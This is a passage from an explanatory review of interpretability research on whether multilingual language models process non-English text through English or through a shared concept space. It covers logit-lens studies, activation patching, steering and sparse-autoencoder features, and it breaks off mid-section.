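Most decoder models are trained on far more English than any other language. The training text of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, is 89.7% English and about 0.13% Chinese. An efficient way for such a network to answer a question in Chinese would be to translate it into English, work out the answer there and translate that back into Chinese. If Llama-2 does this, its shared space is the part of the network that handles English.

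*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for this detour with the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state from the middle of a network as if it were the final one. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020.

### From "fleur" to "flower" to 花

To predict the next token, a decoder compares its last hidden state h with an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product gives each token t a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

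logit(t) = u_t · h

P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), summed over all tokens s

Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so an experimenter can apply these two steps to a state from, say, layer 20. The result is the prediction the network would make if it stopped there.

One of Wendler and colleagues' prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* and leaves the Chinese blank. The correct next token is 花 ("flower"). At the position where Llama-2 predicts this token, the logit lens produces nothing sensible in the early layers. In the middle layers it produces "flower", although the prompt contains no English. 花 becomes the top prediction only near the last layer.

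They repeated this with 139 Chinese words. Each is a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary, as is its English translation, so the lens gives a probability for both directly. Besides translating words, the model had to repeat a Chinese word and to solve a cloze task, which means filling a blank in a description, such as something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In translation and cloze, all three sizes went through the same phases. These are the figures for the largest model, translating into Chinese:

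| Layers | Favoured language | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | About 14 bits |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low |

Entropy measures how widely the prediction spreads over the vocabulary. An even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give 15 bits, and an even split between two tokens 1 bit. The prediction therefore seems to settle around layer 41, 30 layers before the Chinese word overtakes the English one. German, French and Russian gave similar results. English usually came first even in the repetition task, where the prompt already contained the answer, although in that task Chinese words rose alongside their English equivalents.

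### Two explanations for the English phase

The network might translate *fleur* into "flower" and then process it as English text. Or its middle layers might represent the concept of a flower in a language-neutral form that is closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for 花. A hypothetical model with two-number vectors shows how the second explanation could work. The first number represents flower-related content, and the second represents how strongly the context calls for Chinese.

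| Token | Output vector | Logit for state (2, 0) | Logit for state (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 花 | (2, 3) | 4 | 10 |

The state (2, 0) contains only content. If "flower" and 花 were the only two tokens, the logit lens would still give "flower" a probability of 88%, because its output vector has the larger content number. Raising the state's second number to 2 gives 花 a probability of 98%. The lens would show English followed by Chinese, even though the network never translated anything into English.

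Wendler and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that heavy exposure to English has placed English output vectors closer to the concepts. Their evidence is a measure called token energy, which compares how close a state is to the output vectors with how close the output vectors are to one another:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t / average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens

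A typical output vector would score about 1. The largest model's hidden states scored around 0.2 through the first 70 layers, including the 30 in which English led, and then rose to 0.3 as Chinese overtook English. Most of the state therefore pointed in directions that the logit lens can't detect. Those directions could hold the context, the instruction to write Chinese, or details of the concept that no single word expresses.

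This is good evidence that the middle state is more than the output vector for "flower". But the final states, from which the model produces 花, have a token energy of only 0.3, so a state can strongly predict a particular word and still score low. Token energy also doesn't show what the part of the state it fails to detect represents, and some of that part could be specific to English.

### Content words and steering

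Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the bias is strong enough to call the space English-centred. They had four models write 720 sentences each, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the hidden states. Only Aya-23 lists Mandarin among its training languages, but English words preceded Mandarin ones in all four models:

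| Model | Languages it was built for | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of languages rises. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya-23 doesn't fit this, since it has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 but the lowest share.

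In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, nouns and verbs often appeared in English before they appeared in the output language, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. When Llama-3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" preceded *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English word preceded *du* or *le*. This pattern fits better with a network that selects concepts and then builds the sentence in French than with one that composes an English sentence and translates it. A network that translated should produce English function words as well.

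Schut and colleagues also tested steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic:

h ← h + γv, where for example v = h("love") − h("hate")

The number γ sets the strength of the push. The researchers derived vectors for 72 words in five languages and counted a trial as a success if the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Vectors derived from English generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language and a vector from that language was available. They infer that the models choose these words in English. But the models were trained on much more English, so English examples may give a more accurate estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

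Shared concepts explain another of their experiments more easily. They took a question about a capital city in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed the hidden states. The models could still answer, with accuracy between that of the two languages, and the mixture mainly changed the language of the answer. This would happen if each state were the sum of a fact and a language, as in the additive equation for encoders. However, the models favored answering in English.

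### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a concept space to code, arithmetic, images and sound. It proposes that a model maps all its kinds of input into one space, where items with similar meanings lie close together, and that researchers can read that space using the vocabulary of the dominant language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from sight, hearing and other sources.

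They first showed that the English phase also occurs in ordinary text. When Llama-3 read the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. Other kinds of input gave similar results:

- In arithmetic, the state for "5+3" was more similar to the state for "two plus six" than to states for sums with a different value.
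- After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", a natural continuation in English but not in Python.
- When LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, processed plain coloured images, the closest token to a patch was the English name of its colour up to about 20% of the time.

Wu, Yu and colleagues then intervened on these states to check that later layers use them. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the states for "two" and "three" just before the model produced the last number. At the best strength, more than 90% of the outputs changed to the form "4=1+2+1", in which the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added 1 to keep the sum correct. In Python code, a vector made from the words "start" and "end" got Llama-2 to write "range(0, end)" instead of "range(end)" in up to 67% of 159 cases. In Chameleon, another model that takes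 images, replacing the states for one colour in an image with the output vector for another colour's name also changed the model's answers.

These interventions show that directions associated with English words affect how the network handles non-English inputs, but not that it converts those inputs into English. In the invented model, adding the output vector for "flower" to the state (2, 2) would raise the content number to 5. The logit of 花 would rise from 10 to 16 and the logit of "flower" would reach 15, so the most likely output would still be Chinese.

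Wu, Yu and colleagues got a different result from Schut and colleagues when they steered by sentiment. They pushed Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text towards positive or negative sentiment, using vectors for the difference between "good" and "bad" in either English or the language of the text. The English vectors worked about as well as the others. The choice of language may have mattered less here because sentiment is a much broader target than a particular word.

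### Models trained on less English

If the favoured language depends on the training text, a model trained mostly on Chinese should favour Chinese in its middle layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues found this in Baichuan-2, whose middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens closest to its hidden states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a network can have a shared space that cannot be decoded into any language with the logit lens.

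Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters and different amounts of Japanese in their training text:

| Model | English and Japanese in training | Middle layers when the output is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% and 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, with further training on 10% and 90% | English and Japanese |
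| LLM-jp | 50% and 50% | Mostly Japanese |

The favoured language also depended on the output language, which would not happen if the model had one fixed working language. In LLM-jp, the middle layers gave more probability to English than to Japanese when the output was French, but more to Japanese when it was Chinese.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a few questions whose answers vary between cultures, such as the month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured answers that reflected the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers moved towards the right answer. The questions were too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that the dominant language can influence content as well as the choice of words.

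To vary the amount of English directly, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small decoders on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They used a tool that breaks a network's computation into features, each of which is active for only some inputs, and gave each feature f a multilingual score:

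H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active texts that are in language l. The score is 0 if the feature responds to only one language and highest if it responds equally to all of them. In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern.

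A shared space can therefore form without English. Increasing the share of English raised the overlap between English features and those of the other languages from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%, which is hard to explain if English connects them. These models had only 178 million parameters. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined larger models and found that many languages share features for grammatical concepts, both in the largely English Llama-3-8B and in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

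### Does the logit lens favour English?

The logit lens can only output single tokens, and English words are more likely than others to be single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. Of the words Wendler and colleagues selected, 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, the lens shows only the first. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives an English example, in which lenses decode "black" from a state that carries information about a black hole. Tokenization may explain why Chinese words, all of them single tokens, rose as early as English ones in the repetition task, while words in other languages rose later.

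A second problem is that training fits the output vectors only to the last layer, and middle layers may use different coordinates. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a map from each layer's states to the final ones. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a map trained to reproduce the final prediction would learn to turn a state for "flower" into 花, hiding any intermediate step in English. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a lens that instead uses a state's average effect on present and future outputs across many texts. Its basic version still reads out single tokens.

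Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, analysed hidden states without using the vocabulary. At each layer of BLOOM and mGPT, another multilingual decoder, they modelled each language's states as a cloud with its own centre and spread, then calculated how likely each state was to belong to each cloud. If the models translated everything into English, many states from other languages should fall in the English cloud. Most fell in their own language's cloud, even in the middle layers, and no language consistently drew states from the others. Those that fell elsewhere were in Hindi's cloud more often than in English's, possibly because of how Hindi text uses punctuation.

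This test has the opposite weakness, because each language has its own centroid and a state can stay in the Chinese cluster while its content is organised in an English way. Also, neither model is as dominated by English as Llama-2.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the different methods to the same hidden states, using exam questions in ten languages other than English. The ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens or the cloud method did, and both of those favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially large in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In two models with published training checkpoints, the lens and the cloud method rarely agreed on the main language at any stage of training.

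Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so the methods can't be checked against a correct answer. But a fixed bias in the lens can't fully explain the English phase, because the same lens showed a stronger English signal in Llama-2 than in Aya-23 or Apertus, a highly multilingual Swiss model, on translation tasks where the possible answers were known. The models also have different vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

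### Telling "English" from "nearer to English"

A better test would use distinctions that English doesn't make. French *tu* and German *du* are informal words for "you", and *vous* and *Sie* are formal ones. A network that translated French into English before writing German would lose this difference at "you" and have to guess it from the context. A concept state that was only close to "you" could preserve the difference in directions that the logit lens cannot detect. Interventions could also help distinguish the two explanations. Removing the English part of a middle state should also remove the content if the network works in English, but should leave the content intact if it works in a concept space.

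Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that language and content are at least partly separable. They applied activation patching to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, using passages that it translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied states from runs on unrelated passages.

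Copying the state from a good run that translated into English began to switch the output to English at layer 15 or 16, and eventually did so in 68% to 94% of cases. The switch did not depend on content, because states from unrelated passages worked just as well. Adding the average difference between good and bad runs had the same effect, so a single direction was enough.

Content began to affect the answers at layer 17. In a reading test with four options per question, a state from the same question in a language the model handled better gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never did better than chance. The choice of a particular non-English language was settled only at about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

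The donor prompts in the first experiment asked for English, so it isn't surprising that they produced it. More importantly, the signal was independent of the passage and took effect before the content did. Some of the English that the logit lens finds may therefore be a default output language that later layers override. However, the experiment covers only the last token of the prompt, and the network could already have processed the content in an English form at earlier positions.

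Shared spaces also form in models trained on little or no English, which is fairly strong evidence that a literal step of translating into English is not the general mechanism. The evidence is weaker for models such as Llama-2, where English could still shape the concepts themselves. Testing this requires replacing a concept without changing the language, ideally using a state built from languages other than English.

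## Swapping concepts between languages inside a model

Activation patching can replace the concept in a hidden state without changing the language. Unlike patching between separately trained models, patching within one multilingual model needs no rotation, because both runs use the same coordinates.

Similarity scores can't replace a swapping test, because cosine similarity and CKA depend mostly on the directions in which vectors are largest, while later layers may depend on a direction in which they are small. For example, if later layers use only the second number of a two-number state, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) would lead to opposite outputs even though their cosine similarity is 0.98. The states (10, 1) and (−10, 1) would lead to the same output despite a similarity of −0.98. Replacing one state with the other shows whether the output changes.

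### Books and lemons

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt contained five example word translations, then a new word and an opening quotation mark, and the model had to supply the translation. In one example, the source prompt contains the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian (*libro*), and the target prompt contains the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese (柠檬). The researchers copied the hidden state at the final quotation mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

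If the model worked out the language and the concept together, the output would switch straight from 柠檬 to *libro* at some layer. Over 200 pairs of prompts, they found an intermediate stage:

| Layer of the patch | Main output | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book | Italian |

*Limone* is not the correct answer to either prompt. At layer 12, the copied state already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain the concept "book", so the target run still takes its own concept from the French word earlier in the prompt and expresses it in Italian. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains "book".

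Before layer 12, the state at the quotation mark seems to hold little beyond the format of the prompt. Dumas and colleagues replaced it with states from prompts that had the same layout but random words in random languages, where no translation was possible. The model still translated "lemon" into Chinese as accurately as before.

Qian and Scherrer also found that language took effect before content, but many non-English output languages took effect only after content. The choice of languages may explain the difference. Their late cases included close relatives, such as Ukrainian and Russian, and languages with different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese. Qian and Scherrer group well-resourced Latin-alphabet languages, which would include Italian, with English. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found that the concept came first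 when models recalled facts. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the *limone* stage was less pronounced, so these models may work out the language and the concept at overlapping layers.

### One concept state from five languages

Two hypotheses fit these results. The first is that a state can be separated into a concept part and a language part, as in the additive equation for encoders. The second is that concept and language are entangled, so the network represents "book in German" as a unit and has a procedure for turning German units into Italian words. A separable design, like an interlingua, needs only one decoding procedure for each output language, while an entangled design needs one for each ordered pair of languages.

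To compare the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the word being translated. They copied the state at the end of the German word for "book" onto the end of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The concept is transferred to the quotation mark over several layers, so patching only one would leave part of the concept "lemon" in place. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model tended to write the Chinese word for "book". This changed the concept without changing the output language, but an entangled network could produce the same result by using its procedure for German and Chinese.

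The deciding test used an average. The researchers ran the "book" concept through five prompts, with the input word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and a different output language each time. They then patched in the mean of the five states. Write z for a state. If the states are separable, the mean is

average z = z(book) + average z(language)

so the concept survives intact and only the language parts blur together. If the states are entangled, the mean is a mixture of five language-specific units, and the network may have no procedure for translating it.

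Averaging over several languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, but averaging over five sets of examples in a single language pair did not, so the gain came from using several languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when the model maps one language poorly to the concept. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

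This is good evidence for separable states, though an entangled network could perhaps pass the test too. Each of the five units might activate its own procedure at a fifth of the usual strength, and the procedures would reinforce one another because all five would favour the same Chinese word. One of the five input words was also Chinese, so the average included a state that came from the answer itself.

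The five prompts contained no English, as input or output. A state built entirely from other languages can therefore carry a concept, which counts against the idea that the model needs an English word at that position. The result doesn't rule out English categories, because the model could have mapped all five words to the same concept as English defines it.

Averaged states also worked in a task other than translation. Dumas and colleagues gave the model a list of words with their definitions, ending with a new word to define, and replaced that word's states with averaged states for another concept. The model then defined the other concept. A separate model compared these definitions with dictionary definitions and scored them about as high as, or higher than, those the model wrote normally. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model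 seems to form similar states for both tasks.

All these concepts came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture. Words for such things have close equivalents in most languages, so these concepts are the most likely to have a common state. The researchers did not test words without close equivalents, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

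### When concept states become interchangeable in training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the averaging test to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens of text in mainly European languages. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens. The test covered 398 nouns, including abstract and rare ones, translated by people.

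Their version is stricter in two ways. The average never includes English or either language of the target prompt, which removes the problem with the Chinese input word. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They also required the model to get the whole word right, while Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of its first token. Scoring only the first token can hide errors, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

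In their illustration, they prompt the model to translate the Estonian word *seelik* ("skirt") into French and patch in the concept of a mill. The patch succeeds if the model writes *moulin*, French for "mill". As a baseline, they had the model translate the Estonian word for "mill" without a patch.

For most language pairs, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation at every stage of training. Shared concept states therefore appeared early, at about the time the model learned to translate, and kept improving. Körner and colleagues found little sign that the model first builds a separate concept space for each language and merges them later.

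Another test used states from a prompt that only asked the model to repeat an English word. When the output was English, these states worked best at first, though the non-English averages worked nearly as well. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the English states did no better than the non-English averages and sometimes did worse. If the model used English as its working language, its English states should have had an advantage.

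Patching in a concept state improved on ordinary translation most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. This order matches their shares of the training text, which were about 50%, 3–4% and 2–3% for most of training. The input language made less difference, since the patch replaces much of what the model has computed from the input word. So a model can be better at mapping a language's words into the shared space than at producing words in that language from it.

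Word frequency mattered too. When the output was in English, the model got the most frequent words right early in training but almost never got some of the rarest right. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, patching did worse than ordinary translation.

### What the improvements consist of

The improvement over ordinary translation may not mean that the averaged states were better than the normal ones. To see what had improved, Körner and colleagues had native speakers classify the patched model's English, Chinese and Russian answers.

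Some of the gains came from the patch leading the model to choose the intended sense of an ambiguous word. French *avocat* means both "attorney" and "avocado". When the expected answer was "attorney", the model sometimes wrote "avocado" without the patch but "attorney" with it. The other languages mostly have separate words for the two, such as Spanish *abogado* and *aguacate*, so their average represented only the "attorney" meaning. The model also translated Spanish *mañana* as "morning" without the patch and as "tomorrow" with it.

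Other gains came from the model copying fewer words that it should have translated. For example, it copied French *tour* into English as "tour" without the patch, but wrote "tower" with it. Such copying was common early in training, so the baseline was sometimes low for reasons unrelated to concepts.

The comparison is therefore uneven. In the ordinary run, the model has to work out what an ambiguous French word means, while in the patched run it receives a state, averaged over several other languages, that already resolves the ambiguity. These examples weaken the claim that averaging improves translation, but not the claim that the states are interchangeable, because a state that represents a concept rather than a French word should not carry an ambiguity that exists only in French.

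Patched answers that missed the exact word were more often partly right than completely wrong, for example "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". Often the patch had moved the general meaning into the new language but not the specific word.

### The part played by translations

EuroLLM's training text included translations throughout, so its early shared space isn't evidence that concepts become interchangeable without translations. For the first 90% of training, most of these translations were to or from English. In the last 10%, the developers used texts with translations in many languages. Ordinary translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and patched answers matched the exact expected word more often. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new translations, but the developers had also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%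 and reduced the share of English.

The test was repeated on two larger models, with English output only. OLMo-2 7B was trained on English text that probably included other languages by accident. Concept patching worked in OLMo-2 too, but less well, and it improved as training went on. Patching in English states generally worked better than patching in non-English averages, so English may have a privileged place in a model trained on little else. Apertus 8B, which was trained on 1,811 languages, already passed the test at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens.

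Another reason for caution is that the prompts require the model to connect two languages. A model might have a special procedure for translation and use shared concept states only when a prompt requires them. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that translation does have its own mechanism. They looked for the attention heads that matter most when a model translates from English into one other language. (Attention heads are units, several per layer, that copy information between positions.) They added up the average outputs of these heads to get a single vector for the task, then used it to steer the model on new prompts.

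Vectors derived from translation into Spanish, German or French raised the rank of the correct word in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. With "password" as the input, applying a vector made both *contraseña* (Spanish) and 密码 (Chinese) more likely in the same run of Llama-3.2-3B. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same for every translation direction.

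Removing the vector's direction made translation worse but changed accuracy on other tasks by at most one or two points. The instruction to translate is therefore partly separate from the network's other abilities, and it is shared across languages. This fits the separable hypothesis, since one general instruction would be of little use if the network had a different procedure for each pair of languages. Because the instruction is partly separate, success on a translation prompt cannot show that the network uses the same concept states when it answers a question in Korean.

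The definition experiment is some evidence that it does. In Qian and Scherrer's reading test, states copied from a language the model handled well raised accuracy in another. This may not be further evidence, because the copied state could have contained only the answer letter, which is the same in every language. The researchers copied the state at the word "Answer:", just before the model chose A, B, C or D, and at layer 17 the patched run gave the donor run's answer 80% of the time.

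### Grammatical features

All of these patches except Laiyk and colleagues' replaced whole hidden states, which hold many kinds of information at once. A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into smaller parts. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each state x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ

The vector b is a constant, each vᵢ is a direction called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this state. Most strengths are zero in any given state. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun.

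Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained linear classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, and identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier. For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

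They then removed features to see which ones the classifiers depended on. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. The features were largely specific to each grammatical value, and the sets for two different values overlapped by only 14% on average. The overlap was higher for values that languages express together, such as masculine and singular in French *il* ("he").

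The researchers add the classifier themselves, so its accuracy shows what information a state contains but not how the model uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed the strengths of these features while the model was translating, and report that this altered its behaviour in precise ways. This is better evidence than classifier accuracy that the features have a common role across languages.

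### Following one question through the network

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study that traced how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce a behaviour. In one case, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Willison (2025), the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in all three languages.

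An experimenter can change three parts of the question separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. According to ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers swapped each one, replacing "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another. Features shared by several languages were mostly in the middle layers, and Haiku had more of them than smaller models.

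These swaps go further than the experiment with books and lemons, because they separate what the model does to a concept from the concept itself. But an antonym is a very simple relation. Some of the interventions also required setting features to about four times their usual strength, which may push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

Harrasse and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to examine what determines the output language of their small five-language models. A transcoder imitates the operation that follows attention in each layer, using features that can affect all later layers. For prompts such as a list of seasons, the late layers relied on features specific to one language, some of which were active on at least half of the tokens in that language.

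Researchers tested the language-specific features in late layers by setting those of one language to zero and adding those of another. The correct word in the new language rose well up the model's ranking, but moving it to first place usually took further changes. The language features therefore help select the output language, along with other parts of the network. A four-layer model lacked the pattern of language-specific early and late layers with shared middle layers, so this pattern may require a certain depth.

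### Attention heads for verb endings

A model can share a circuit between languages only if they require the same operation, and grammars differ in which operations they require. Spanish verbs change with the subject (*yo hablo*, *tú hablas*), Swedish verbs do not, and English verbs do so only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used these differences to study subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five families of models.

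Each prompt named a verb, asked for its present tense and supplied a pronoun. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the pronoun and the correct ending, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. To score a head, they used the difference Δ between the logits of the right and wrong endings:

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

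The clean run has the pronoun that matches the right ending, and the corrupted run has the other pronoun. Suppose Δ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching one head. The patch recovers 2 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the head's score is 0.25.

The scores for all the heads form a map of where agreement happens in a model. Maps for languages with verb endings resembled one another, including those for languages that are not closely related. A second measure, which also works for languages without verb endings, showed that maps for languages with endings had much less in common with maps for languages without them. The map for English was more like those of the first group in exactly the cases where English verbs take an ending. Shared vocabulary and the amount of training text can't easily explain this, because both are the same for "I speak" and "she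 speaks".

The important heads also directed more attention to the pronoun in languages with verb endings (29%) than in the others (18%). Gidi and colleagues report that heads important in two languages divided their attention very similarly in both, with a score of about 0.93. This score is less impressive than it looks because the comparison used only three categories (the pronoun, the verb and everything else), and "everything else" received most of the attention in every group. Even the average profiles of languages with and without verb endings would have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

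A more basic limit is that every patch stayed within one language. The experiment shows that Spanish and Russian, for example, can depend on the same heads, but not that a head's output from a Spanish sentence would work in a Russian one. The same head could represent "second person singular" differently in the two languages. The prompts also resembled grammar exercises more than normal text.

### Similar features that do not swap cleanly

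Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, exchanged features between languages and found that similarity was an unreliable guide to the result. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They then compared the written solutions two languages at a time:

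1. They took a hidden state from each solution, at the same distance from the end.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe each state with up to 128 active features.
3. For features active in both states, they replaced the strengths in one language with those from the other.
4. They rebuilt the state, let the model continue, and measured how far the probabilities of the next token had changed.

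The measure of change was KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. To compare models with different numbers of common features, they subtracted the value for pairs in the same language and divided by the number of features exchanged:

disruption per feature = (KL between languages − KL within a language) / number of common features

The experiments used two autoencoders, one ordinary and one also trained to give similar features to the same problem in every language. If similar features were interchangeable, swapping features from the second autoencoder should have caused less disruption.

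| Model | Active features in common (ordinary autoencoder) | Average gain in CKA from the second autoencoder | Layers where it reduced disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The second autoencoder raised similarity in every model, but it reliably reduced disruption only in the two Qwen models. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its disruption per feature more than tripled at layer 17. In Gemma, both languages shared nearly all the active features even with the ordinary autoencoder, but swapping the features' strengths changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

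In 25 of 28 comparisons, however, features from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than features from a different problem or the same feature strengths in shuffled order. One exception was Gemma with the ordinary autoencoder, where features from a different problem were no more disruptive than those from the same one, so the features its languages share may carry little information about the problem. Across the models, the features shared most consistently between languages responded to things like the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces an answer, rather than to steps in the calculation.

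These results concern autoencoder features. Both autoencoders described the same unchanged models, so the additional similarity came from how Bogdanov and Huang trained the second one. The results show that a method can produce features that look more alike without being easier to exchange, which is a serious warning for anyone who infers common circuits from similarity scores. They do not show that states that a model itself aligns cannot be exchanged.

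Some of the disruption may also come from exchanging features between different steps of the solution, rather than between different languages. The model wrote each solution independently, so 50 tokens from the end it might be adding two prices in German but already stating the total in French. Exchanging features between those points would disrupt the model even if it represented both steps identically in every language. Several solutions per language would help separate the two causes, but the experiment had only one. In the translation prompts, by contrast, the copied state and the one it replaced had the same role, which made a clean exchange much easier.

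In Gemma-3-4B, Qian and Scherrer found that fifty features were enough to describe 91% to 95% of the difference between two closely related output languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, but changing the relevant features did not switch the language. Even copying whole states switched it only slightly more often than chance errors did. When the target was English, copying whole states worked in 76% to 97% of cases, but editing the features that best matched English had no effect. A different autoencoder might find features that do control the switch, so the failure is evidence more about these features than about the network.

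## What stays specific to each language

A model can give a different fact or opinion when the same question is asked in another language. A model that fitted the additive equation exactly would not do this, because it would process the same content in every language and only mark it as French or Hindi.

Suppose a model describes a wedding dress as white in English and as red in Chinese. It might have two concepts, because the English and Chinese terms cover different garments. It might have one concept that it associates with white in English text and with red in Chinese text. Or it might process the dress identically in both languages until the late layers, which make the colour word that usually follows in that language more likely.

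### How separate the language labels are

Even the language-identity component is less simple than the equation implies. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested whether languages behave as independent properties in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which make 28 pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the output vectors of words from those of their translations and averaged the results. This gave a direction γ, for example from English to French. They compared directions with a corrected dot product:

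⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ₂

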